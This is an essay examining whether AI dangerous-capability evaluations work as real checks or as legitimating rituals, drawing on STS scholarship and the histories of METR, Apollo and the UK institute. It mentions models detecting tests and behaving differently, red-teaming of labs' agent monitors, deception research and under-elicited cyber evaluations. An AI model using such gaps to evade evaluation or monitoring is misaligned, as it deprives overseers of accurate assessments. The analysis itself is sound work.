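# Dangerous-capability evaluations of AI: a working check or a legitimating ritual?

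## The prediction, the terms and what would count as a test of it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to carry out long tasks on its own. AI companies run them before releasing a new model, and so do a few outside bodies, including the nonprofit METR and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The company then publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what users can get from the model. The larger companies also have a safety framework, a public policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has said it will add protections or hold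 a model back.

In a basic cybersecurity evaluation, evaluators set up a small network with no internet connection, put a server with a known flaw on it, and hide a short string of text in a file that only the server's administrator can open. They give the model a command line, a description of the goal and a limit on how many commands it may run. The model scans the server, works out which software is running, tries different ways to break in and reads the error messages. If it reports the right string, a script marks the attempt as a success.

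If the model succeeds in three out of ten attempts, the evaluators can report a success rate of 30%. They can also count the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would pass by that standard about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). Better prompts, better tools or extra training may raise both figures. Researchers call the use of such methods elicitation, and a low score can result from a weak model or weak elicitation.

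The evaluators repeat the exercise over, say, forty tasks of rising difficulty and add up the results. Someone at the company then has to compare the total with a threshold such as "could let an unskilled person attack a well-defended organisation", which no task in the set measured. Between the task and the release, people have to decide which dangers to test for, who is competent to judge them, what a score means outside the test, who may see it, and what follows if it is bad.

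Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines science and technology as social activities, have watched people make decisions of this sort in laboratories, schools, audit firms and weapons programmes. Their work gives grounds for a pessimistic prediction that AI evaluation will become a ritual that reassures the public and licenses the activity being examined, whatever the examiners find.

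### Where the prediction comes from

Philosophers had long tried to define what separates science from non-science. The American sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists themselves draw the line when money, authority or independence depends on it, which he called boundary work. His main case is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who presented science as empirical and useful when his rival was the Church, but as abstract and pure when his rivals were engineers, who could point to steam engines and telegraphs that owed little to theory. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences similarly shifted the line within a single 1982 report. It separated basic university research from applied technology when it argued against government secrecy controls, but blurred the distinction when it reminded legislators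 how much technology owes to basic research.

Gieryn expected boundary work when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, to shut out rivals in its own field as amateurs or pseudo-scientists, or to keep its autonomy while someone else takes the blame for bad consequences. He did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Science really is both pure and applied, and people choose the true description that serves them. AI evaluators would be doing the same if, as a profession, they called their work rigorous science when claiming authority over what is dangerous, and immature science when somebody proposed to make the results binding, even if both descriptions were accurate.

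The word "ritual" comes from Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society*, he argued that political demands for accountability had caused auditing to spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. A ritual of verification, a phrase from his subtitle, is checking that produces comfort and legitimacy whether or not it detects faults. Even an auditor who finds many faults may be performing a ritual, if everyone would have been just as reassured had the auditor found none.

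Power argues that failure does not end the practice of auditing. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, people blame the particular auditor and ask for stricter audits, so the scandal leads to more auditing. Power has also acknowledged the limits of the thesis, notably in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022). In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power wrote that theories built on legitimacy are good at explaining why organisations adopt practices of doubtful efficacy, but less good at explaining how adoption happens and why the practices persist and grow under criticism. To address this, *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) outlines a model of how the audit trail, the record that makes later checking possible, shapes an organisation. For AI, this means that the prediction is better supported on why companies would take up evaluations than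 on what happens to those evaluations several years later.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic explanation of how an organisation can keep a large apparatus of checking and go on working much as before. Organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because society regards them as marks of a responsible organisation, and adopting them brings legitimacy and resources even where it does nothing for the work. The official procedures often clash with what the work requires, so managers let practice diverge from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Hospitals, for instance, treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. The organisation relies instead on confidence and good faith, which accrediting agencies, boards and government departments help to maintain by taking credentials and vague goals at face value. Meyer and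 Rowan expected most of this where the technology is ambiguous and the output is hard to appraise, which is a fair description of the safety of an AI model.

Meyer and Rowan held that institutionalised organisations seek to minimise inspection and evaluation, because inspectors may find something embarrassing and because inspecting implies that someone might be incompetent or dishonest. This fits AI companies badly, since they publish many evaluations and invite some outsiders in. Perhaps the companies have made inspection ceremonial, which Meyer and Rowan also allow for, or perhaps they are not the kind of organisation the two had in mind. A theory that can account for both the avoidance of inspection and an abundance of it risks explaining everything. Meyer and Rowan also took no position on whether ceremonial organisations serve society badly. They thought that public displays of good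 faith commit people to making things work backstage, and that this is "in no way fraudulent".

Sociologists of technology have studied how people draw conclusions about the world from tests. Trevor Pinch treated tests as technology's counterpart to experiments in science. People use a test done under one set of conditions to learn about another, so somebody has to argue that the two are alike in the ways that matter. Donald MacKenzie's 1989 study of intercontinental missiles is the best-known example. American crews fired missiles from California towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, and engineers estimated accuracy from the results. In a war the same missiles would have flown other routes, to Soviet targets. In a passage quoted in Marres and Stark's *Put to the Test* (2020), MacKenzie observed that people accept most test results "routinely as fact" although neither logic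 nor reality suffices to explain why. The rest of the explanation is convention, in that accredited practitioners agree among themselves on what adequate testing is. MacKenzie thought this agreement was always open to challenge, but he did not think the results were therefore worthless.

The same gap exists between a practice server with a planted flaw and the network of a real hospital or bank. An AI model may also detect that it is probably being tested and behave differently, a problem missile engineers never had.

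Marres and Stark want sociologists to pay less attention to a test's results and more to its consequences. Their example is nuclear testing. American and Soviet weapons tests spread radioactive strontium-90, and in 1959 *Consumer Reports*, a magazine better known for testing cars and household appliances, reported finding it in milk. A committee of citizens and scientists in St. Louis asked families to send in their children's milk teeth and collected almost 15,000 in the first year. The teeth of children born in 1954 contained four times as much strontium-90 as those of children born in 1951. Historians credit the survey with a part in bringing about the partial test ban treaty of 1963. So STS does not support only one answer. In this case, a powerful institution's tests led other people to run their own, which helped to stop the original tests.

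### From the general theory to AI

Gieryn, MacKenzie, and Meyer and Rowan wrote decades before anyone ran a dangerous-capability evaluation. An essay on MacKenzie from the field's learned society, 4S's *Donald MacKenzie’s Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, includes the remark that his ideas about weapons testing may apply to AI, which is an invitation more than an application. The prediction as a whole is therefore a reconstruction. Put together from these texts and transferred to AI, it comes to four claims:

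1. Companies and the researchers close to them will define which AI dangers count and who may judge them (from Gieryn).
2. A formal structure of tests, thresholds and reports will grow up with only loose links to what the companies build and release (from Meyer and Rowan).
3. Readers will accept test scores as facts about the world because accredited people do, without an adequate argument that the test resembles the world (from Pinch and MacKenzie).
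4. The comfort that evaluations provide will not depend on what they find, and failures will lead to more evaluation of the same kind (from Power).

Critics of AI companies reached similar conclusions through the idea of "washing", a term borrowed from greenwashing. In the late 2010s, critics began to accuse technology companies of ethics washing, which meant publishing principles and setting up ethics boards to keep binding rules away. Safety-washing, an extension of this charge, means presenting work or results as evidence of safety when they give little or none.

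AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is an early and full statement of the criticism, published after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on November 1–2, 2023. The opinion piece, from a Dutch research programme, draws on Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who works in system safety, an engineering discipline that developed around aviation and nuclear power. System safety engineers hold that harm arises from how software interacts with people, other machines and its surroundings. On that view, testing the model alone misses these interactions, and certifying "frontier" models, the most capable ones, would shield companies without reducing the danger. AlgoSoc also objected that the summit's guest list left out groups already harmed by AI systems.

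AlgoSoc reinforced the point with a food scandal. Staff at the Peanut Corporation of America found salmonella in the company's peanuts, and the chief executive, Stewart Parnell, had them retest until a result came back negative. Nine people died, and in 2015 a court sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. The comparison is a warning about what AI companies might do, but it is not evidence that they have done it. It also supports a narrower conclusion than the one AlgoSoc drew. The salmonella tests worked, but the arrangement failed because the company being tested decided which results counted. The case is therefore an argument about who controls an evaluation, and it leaves open whether testing a model for dangerous abilities is informative.

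The critics are doing boundary work too. When they say that the safety methods of AI companies "have little to do with actual safety engineering", they claim the field for another profession. Gieryn's point about bad faith applies to them as much as to the companies. Their claim serves their own standing, but it may still be right.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times but, in the researchers' view, defined it too vaguely to build rules on. They surveyed the research literature and examined six exercises with a public record: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on early versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

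They found no agreement on what red-teaming is for or when it has succeeded. Some teams were chosen experts with few limits on time, others were crowdworkers with little time, and others were language models attacking a model. The make-up of the team shaped what it found. Crowdworkers short of time returned to kinds of harmful output that were easy to produce, so dangers that take more work to expose may have gone untested. The organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. In one of these, they released a full set of 38,961 attacks. Anthropic withheld its national-security findings as too sensitive. The organisers usually disclosed what crowdworkers cost, but not what experts cost.

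Feffer and colleagues concluded that using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them so. Their verdict covers only red-teaming as companies describe it in public, and they allowed that companies may do effective work in private. It applies only partly to dangerous-capability evaluations, because most of the exercises they studied looked for harmful outputs of any sort, whereas a capability evaluation tests for a particular ability and, where a safety framework exists, compares the result with a threshold. On paper, that fixes the vagueness they criticized. They also repeat an older warning from security specialists that people who treat a red-team exercise as an audit may learn less from it, because participants then share less about the weaknesses they know of. If regulators come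 to rely on capability evaluations as audits, those evaluations could become less informative for the same reason.

### The rival hypothesis

Nearly everything Feffer and colleagues found would also be expected in a young and honest field. Loose definitions, uneven methods, patchy disclosure and dependence on the companies that own the models are normal before researchers have agreed on how to measure something. The rival hypothesis is that dangerous-capability evaluation is a weak but real check that people are still building. Its supporters can admit that the tests miss things, that the reports overstate what the tests show and that the companies hold too much control. They need only maintain that the results influence some decisions now and that the arrangements are getting stronger.

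The two hypotheses share many predictions, so much of the obvious evidence cannot distinguish between them. Both predict that companies will release models that do well on their safety tests, and that the number of evaluations will grow every year. Evidence of sincerity does not help either. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey on companies developing artificial general intelligence in which 98% of respondents agreed, somewhat or strongly, that such companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Honest commitment of that kind is consistent with a working check, but Meyer and Rowan would expect to find it in a ceremonial one too.

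### Five signs

Five observable signs do separate the hypotheses, though each has an innocent explanation that a fair reader must rule out first.

Outsiders may lose their say in how the problem is defined. This follows from Gieryn's work, and AlgoSoc made the same complaint about Bletchley. But testing whether AI can help with biological weapons requires people who know biology, so a field does nothing wrong by excluding people who lack the relevant knowledge. The sign is present if people who have that knowledge but different interests, such as safety engineers or public-health officials, cannot change what evaluators test for.

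Documents may reassure readers without letting them check the inference from a test score to a claim of safety. A system card can run to hundreds of pages and still leave out the argument for that inference, and MacKenzie found that inferences of this kind rested on convention. A full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, which justifies keeping details from the public but not from every qualified person outside the company.

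Companies also move some thresholds as models come near them. First thresholds are guesses, and a company would be foolish never to revise one. The timing and direction of the change matter, and so does whether the company gave its reason before or after it saw the evaluation result.

Only the company being tested can grant access to its unreleased model, and at first there may be nobody else to pay for the work. Businesses pay their own financial auditors too. An evaluator can accept this dependence for a while if it can publish an unwelcome finding and keep its access afterwards.

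Finally, results may fail to change decisions. This is the plainest form of decoupling, and it deserves more weight than the other four combined. An evaluation would still be a ritual if no result could alter what the company did, even if outsiders helped design it, it was published in full and its funding was independent. A test that reliably kept dangerous models from release would be a real check, even if it was secretive and badly funded.

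### What would count against each hypothesis

Gieryn lists Karl Popper's rule that a claim is scientific only if some observation could refute it among the failed attempts to define science. It is still a good rule for an argument like this one. Suppose a company holds back a model after a bad evaluation. Anyone who believes evaluations are a weak but real check will say the check worked. A determined sceptic can call the halt part of the ritual, because it makes later releases look properly vetted. If releasing a model and withholding it both confirm the ritual hypothesis, the hypothesis has no content.

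Power's definition offers a way out, because it concerns dependence and leaves motive aside. If evaluation is a ritual, the chance that a company goes ahead as planned is about the same after a bad result as after a good one. A halt that a result brought about is evidence against that, however much the company's reputation gained from it. Four conditions keep the rule honest:

- The company had a commercial reason to release the model and gave something up by waiting.
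- The evaluation result was the reason, as opposed to a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready.
- Someone other than the company's own spokespeople can confirm this.
- The model stayed back until the model or its safeguards changed.

A two-week delay that ends with the same model, the same safeguards and a reworded policy does not count. The conditions also apply to smaller decisions, such as adding safeguards or restricting who may use a model, which are likely to be more common than outright halts.

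The phrase "still being built" also lets the rival hypothesis avoid refutation, because nobody can refute a promise of improvement that has no date. By December 2026, three years have passed since the Bletchley summit, which is long enough to show a direction, if not a finished institution. The field's youth can excuse standards that are still low, but not standards that have fallen over that period.

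| Sign | Would count against the ritual | Would count against the weak but real check |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the problem | Outside critics get a danger or a method added that companies had left out | The circle of recognised experts narrows, or stays closed to other professions |
| What documents allow | A qualified outsider checks the reasoning and publishes a disagreement | Reports grow longer while the step from score to safety claim stays uncheckable |
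| Thresholds | A company keeps or tightens a threshold that its model is about to cross | Companies loosen thresholds repeatedly, shortly before or after models reach them |
| Access and money | An evaluator publishes a damaging finding and keeps its access and income | Evaluators come to depend more on the companies, or lose access after criticism |
| Decisions | Bad results lead to costly changes that good results do not | Bad results and good results lead to the same releases |

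No single entry settles the matter. One halted release shows that a result mattered once, and one loosened threshold may have been a sensible correction. The evidence is also skewed. Outsiders rarely hear about a model that engineers fixed before release, which makes evaluation look less effective than it is. They also rarely hear about a bad result that a company buried, which makes evaluation look more effective than it is.

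Each hypothesis may also be true of a different part of the practice. Feffer and colleagues came close to this position when they criticised how red-teaming is presented to the public but allowed that private work could be useful. An evaluation might be a real test that teaches a company's engineers a good deal, even if the system card that summarises it is a ritual that only reassures readers.

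## Who came to count as an expert on dangerous AI capabilities

A language model capable of autonomous replication, meaning it could copy itself to new servers and obtain more computing power, would be hard to switch off. METR (2026) says in its job advertisements that its work led people to take the need to test for this ability for granted. The claim is plausible, although employers have an interest in promoting themselves in advertisements. When the British government looked for partners in 2023, it chose METR, then called ARC Evals, and cited this work.

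Someone first had to think of a danger, and then persuade others that it deserved a test more than the many other things a model might do wrong. Based on Gieryn, we would expect companies and the researchers close to them to choose which dangers to test. They largely did, but many of those researchers had started out as outsiders.

### How catastrophic abilities became the thing to measure

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article critical of the field, traces AI safety's beginnings to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago and wrote about AI systems that improve themselves. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later helped bring such ideas to mainstream researchers. Until quite recently most academics dismissed them as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. Academic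 computer scientists then decided who counted as an expert, and they excluded people worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. Those people built their own forums, training programmes and research organisations.

Nobody can test whether an AI model would cause human extinction, so evaluators looked for abilities it would need to do so. METR, one group of evaluators, began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who co-founded that nonprofit, had run OpenAI's language model alignment team. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.) METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. The group announced its separation from the Center in September 2023 and took its present name that December, according to METR's *Updates* (2026). It now describes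 its purpose as finding out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents "are on track to lose control of them".

Apollo Research opened in London in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers and focused on a different ability, deception, in which a model appears to be aligned and hides that it is not. Apollo Research (2023) argued that deception is a crucial step in many catastrophic scenarios. The organisation planned to audit the companies' models and advise lawmakers writing rules on auditing. It would then have defined the danger, built the test, run it and helped to write the law requiring it, which is the sort of expansion Gieryn expected from a rising profession. But Apollo also wrote that neither the public nor experts, "including us", had an accurate picture of what the best models could do, an admission that would be odd from a profession seeking a monopoly.

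In *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), the sociologists Anna Thieser and Gil Eyal analysed a selected sample of technical safety experiments and identified four ways of making speculative risks tangible: behavioural signatures (outward marks of a hidden tendency), microcosms (small artificial settings that stand in for the world), existence proofs (single cases showing that a behaviour can occur, but not how likely it is) and stress tests. A danger remains speculation if nobody builds an experiment for it, so researchers have some power over which dangers look real.

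National security officials, a second group, had more influence on the tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as its first examples of what could go wrong. Its original advisory board included Christiano and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The usual list of dangerous capabilities looks like the product of an alliance between the two groups. People who feared losing control of AI contributed autonomy and deception, and people whose jobs already involved threats from terrorists and hostile states had every reason to support including biology and hacking.

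### What counted as a credential

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, its parent department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce reported that its team had more than 50 years of collective experience in frontier AI, and suggested that the state's capacity had grown tenfold by this measure. Seven weeks after that, Hogarth put the figure at 150 years in the second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*. By February 2024, AISI reported 165 years of combined experience among two dozen researchers, an average of about seven years each, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024).

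A count of years in frontier AI excludes a virologist's thirty years in the laboratory. Few employers could provide frontier AI experience in 2023, and the Taskforce's early hires came from DeepMind, Microsoft, a university research centre and two AI safety nonprofits. The Taskforce had justified its existence by the need for a neutral third party, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework", but some of the people it hired to evaluate models had worked for those companies. There is a strong innocent explanation, since hardly anyone else knew how to get the best performance from a frontier model on a difficult task.

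METR's hiring depends less on a candidate's CV. Its standing advertisement describes one to three work tests, one or two interviews and, ideally, a trial period of one to four weeks, and it encourages people to apply even if their background does not seem a perfect fit. An applicant from any profession could in principle pass, but people first have to hear about the job and want it, and social networks affect both.

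In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how those networks hold together. They argued that overlapping groups interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly) have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four sites: online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They open with the example of a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Members spread this way through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community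 a continuing voice in all three. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, interprets the study as showing a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and whose members risk coming to think alike.

Ahmed and colleagues described the AI safety community in depth and set aside parallel ones, such as AI ethics. We therefore cannot tell from their study whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields, most of which also have forums, jargon and prizes. They also studied AI safety as a whole, of which dangerous-capability evaluation is only one part.

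Reporting in Transformer offers some evidence of how trust replaces formal credentials. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said it is much easier to take someone already known than "a random person from the internet". Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. These are sensible reasons to work within a small circle, but doing so means that fewer strangers check the work.

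Thieser and Eyal found that AI safety is looser than the profession closed off by degrees and licences that boundary work might lead one to expect. Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025) describes their analysis of 168 postings from the jobs board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. Employers asked for qualities that are in tension, such as academic rigour and industry innovation, or independent thought and teamwork. In their network study, researchers with hybrid credentials connected universities to companies. Yarin Gal, who became the Taskforce's research director and kept an Oxford professorship, fits the description. Thieser and Eyal conclude that AI safety is a "space between fields", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments exchange people and prestige, and that its ambiguities are useful to everyone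 in it. They reject the idea that these ambiguities are signs of immaturity or deception.

That is a third position beside the two hypotheses about evaluation, and it fits the staffing of the institutes better than simple exclusion does. But ambiguous criteria can still exclude people, because when nobody can say exactly what qualifies a candidate, employers have more room to prefer people who resemble them. A sample drawn from 80,000 Hours shows how employers address people who already read its jobs board, but it is little evidence of how they address everyone else.

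### Where "safety" ends

Researchers on bias, discrimination, labour and privacy have their own conferences and mostly call their work AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how separate they are from AI safety researchers, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and authors into safety and ethics by keyword and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined authors in the same field. After five steps through the co-authorship network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

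Roytburg and Miller's other results make the split look less severe. The best-connected 1% of authors carried 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which they present as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Half of the authors with at least two papers matched keywords from both sides. The data also leave out preprints and company reports, where evaluators publish much of their work.

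Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, though many of those papers probably had no reason to discuss the other field. Only 32 were openly confrontational. Researchers seldom dispute the boundary in print, so the remits of institutions are a better place to look for it.

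The UK's AI Safety Institute began with a broad remit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, from 2023, said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* listed the institute's four areas as misuse, societal impacts, systems safety and security, and loss of control. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

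In the same press release Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, although the Taskforce had put cyber and biological risks first. Tyndall, Gieryn's Victorian physicist, shifted his descriptions in much the same way. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias, and that the institute would go on studying risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The government had removed bias from the institute's remit but kept loss of control, the more speculative danger.

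Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent he was deeply concerned about the change (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) disputed the government's idea of security, arguing that frontier models' cyber vulnerabilities make them a threat to national security when armed forces adopt them. The practical change was smaller than the announcement suggested. The AI Security Institute's main report of December 2025 still had a section on societal impacts, covering people's use of AI for political information and emotional support, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

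In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. According to Transformer, Christiano, who had helped define the field from outside government, was head of safety there after the change. In both countries elected governments changed what the subject covered, while people from the original community remained in senior posts. Companies and researchers close to them had a large say in defining the dangers in 2023, but the prediction that they would define them did not account for ministers being able to overrule them by 2025.

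In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would probably accept that definition if asked, but that people in the field often apply a narrower one that treats bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. The narrower definition affects whom policymakers invite and which research gets money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that if people judged every project by the harm it could prevent, bias research and bioweapons research would compete on their merits. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that much published safety work already deals with practical problems in current systems. It warned that tying safety to extinction could turn away people who doubt forecasts of extinction but would support safety measures.

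The argument for testing severe risks separately from bias is that severe risks need specialised tests. Only someone who has grown a virus can write a good test of whether a model helps people to grow one, and the answers may have to stay secret. Evidence of bias, by contrast, often comes from watching a system in public use among many people. Nobody can recall a pandemic, whereas a company can correct a biased model after release, though that may do little for the people it has already harmed. This argument justifies separate teams and methods, but it does not settle how much money each should get or show that bias is unrelated to safety. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, noted that a model could meet the terms of SB 1047, a California bill aimed at mass-casualty events, and still fail the standard of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination.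 If a government institute tests only for mass-casualty risks and calls the result "safety", readers may assume that it also tested for discrimination.

### Who came in, and who stayed at the edge

The early partner lists include experts from outside AI safety research, which contradicts the charge that AI safety researchers kept them out. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* names the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the research organisation RAND and the security firm Trail of Bits. UK AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. These specialists know things that machine learning researchers do not, and the tests would not be credible without them.

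These experts mostly came to answer a question others had already posed: how much could a model help an attacker in their field? The harder test, one of the five signs, is whether people with relevant knowledge and different interests can change what evaluators look for. Safety engineering is a good case. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software who had led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, led the Taskforce's early partnership with Trail of Bits. She later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which was among the critics of the British institute's name change.

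Some of METR's work examines the arrangements around a model as well as the model itself, as system safety engineers recommend. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR also published a proposal for outside investigations of incidents in which agents misbehave. It came to this work through its concern with loss of control, which suggests that the community can widen its methods without handing authority to another profession.

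Social scientists had a place on the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, joined on secondment to develop social evaluations, and the Taskforce's second report announced that it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The decision to drop bias removed part of that agenda. But *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, found less hostility to research on people than the idea of boundary work would suggest. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than others did and had a weaker preference for studies of people over benchmarks and simulations, but they still preferred studies of people for serious present-day risks. Respondents in every field wanted to do more such research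 than they did, and named lack of time and money as the main obstacles. One interviewee's planned study would have cost about $300,000, while another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000.

Cost can shape what evaluators test as much as prejudice can. A benchmark measures what a model can answer, while an uplift study compares people working with and without the model to measure whether its answers help. Two of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed said that many researchers favour uplift studies over other research on people. Bo and colleagues connect this with a preference for methods that fit quantitative optimisation. Interviews and observation could show why a novice misunderstood good instructions or trusted bad ones, but technical researchers knew these methods less well and sometimes distrusted them. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at a conference meant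 to bring the fields together, so the wider community may be less welcoming than the people they interviewed.

Research on deception offers the clearest sign that people from an outside discipline can change the argument. In 2025, researchers compared studies of "scheming" by AI models with 1970s experiments in which scientists claimed to have taught apes language, and warned that a tight-knit group of authors was prone to over-interpret what it saw. Transformer quotes their paper as evidence of the field's insularity, but the first author, Christopher Summerfield, was a cognitive neuroscientist and one of UK AISI's research directors. A government evaluator had hired someone from another science, who then publicly criticised how the field studied one of its central dangers. That counts against the ritual hypothesis on the question of who may define the problem.

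Public-health specialists have gained less recognition as experts. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a writer with more than twenty years in applied public health, mostly in government, recalls several people saying that former government employees are too rigid for AI work. This is one person's experience, and the British institute has recruited many civil servants. But public-health officials know how outbreaks spread and how local services fail, which is relevant to estimating how much damage someone could do with a given amount of help from a model.

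The people who would live with the consequences have had the smallest role. On the Taskforce's first advisory board, the member who came closest to representing them was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. In a letter explaining the new remit to Parliament, Kyle wrote that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but he cited no survey or consultation.

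## How a test result becomes a claim that a model is safe

Once evaluators have chosen a danger to test for, they still need to argue that a test score justifies releasing the model. Suppose a company wants to show that its new model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. Its staff first write a threat model, which describes how such an attack might happen. They choose harmless tasks to stand in for the dangerous parts, try to get the model's best performance on them (called elicitation), and add up the results. They compare the score with a capability threshold, and then somebody senior judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each step rests on an assumption, and an error at any step carries through to the final judgment.

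*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) listed the main assumptions behind dangerous-capability evaluations and concluded that developers could not yet justify many of them. Barnett and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so they shared the fears that led people to build these tests. They wanted regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development where the defence fell short. That rule would have stopped frontier development at once, on their own account of the evidence, but their list is useful even to readers who reject the remedy.

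### From a feared attack to a harmless task

Relying on a threat model means assuming that its authors have thought of every route to harm that matters. Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators might manage this for human misuse if they understood the possible attacks as well as the attackers did. That is difficult when the attacker is a well-funded state, and harder still when the concern is a model acting on its own, because the model may find routes that no human has considered. A team without public-health specialists may also overlook how an outbreak would spread.

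The evaluators then assume that the harmless task measures the dangerous ability. Failing the test is reassuring only if the dangerous thing requires the ability tested, and passing is alarming only if that ability is enough, or nearly enough, to do the dangerous thing. Few tasks meet either condition. A model could fail a virology quiz and still talk a beginner through a procedure, or pass the quiz and give advice that no beginner can follow. Missile engineers faced the same gap between test flights to Kwajalein and flights to a real target, but they knew where the missiles would fly in a war, whereas nobody has a list of the attacks that people will attempt with an AI model.

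### Why failures prove less than successes

Breaking into a practice server and reporting the hidden string demonstrates that a model can break into that server, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the evaluators' prompts, tools and limit on commands. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the evaluators must assume that nobody else will get it to succeed with a different setup.

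Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example of that assumption failing. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common class of flaw. Google researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

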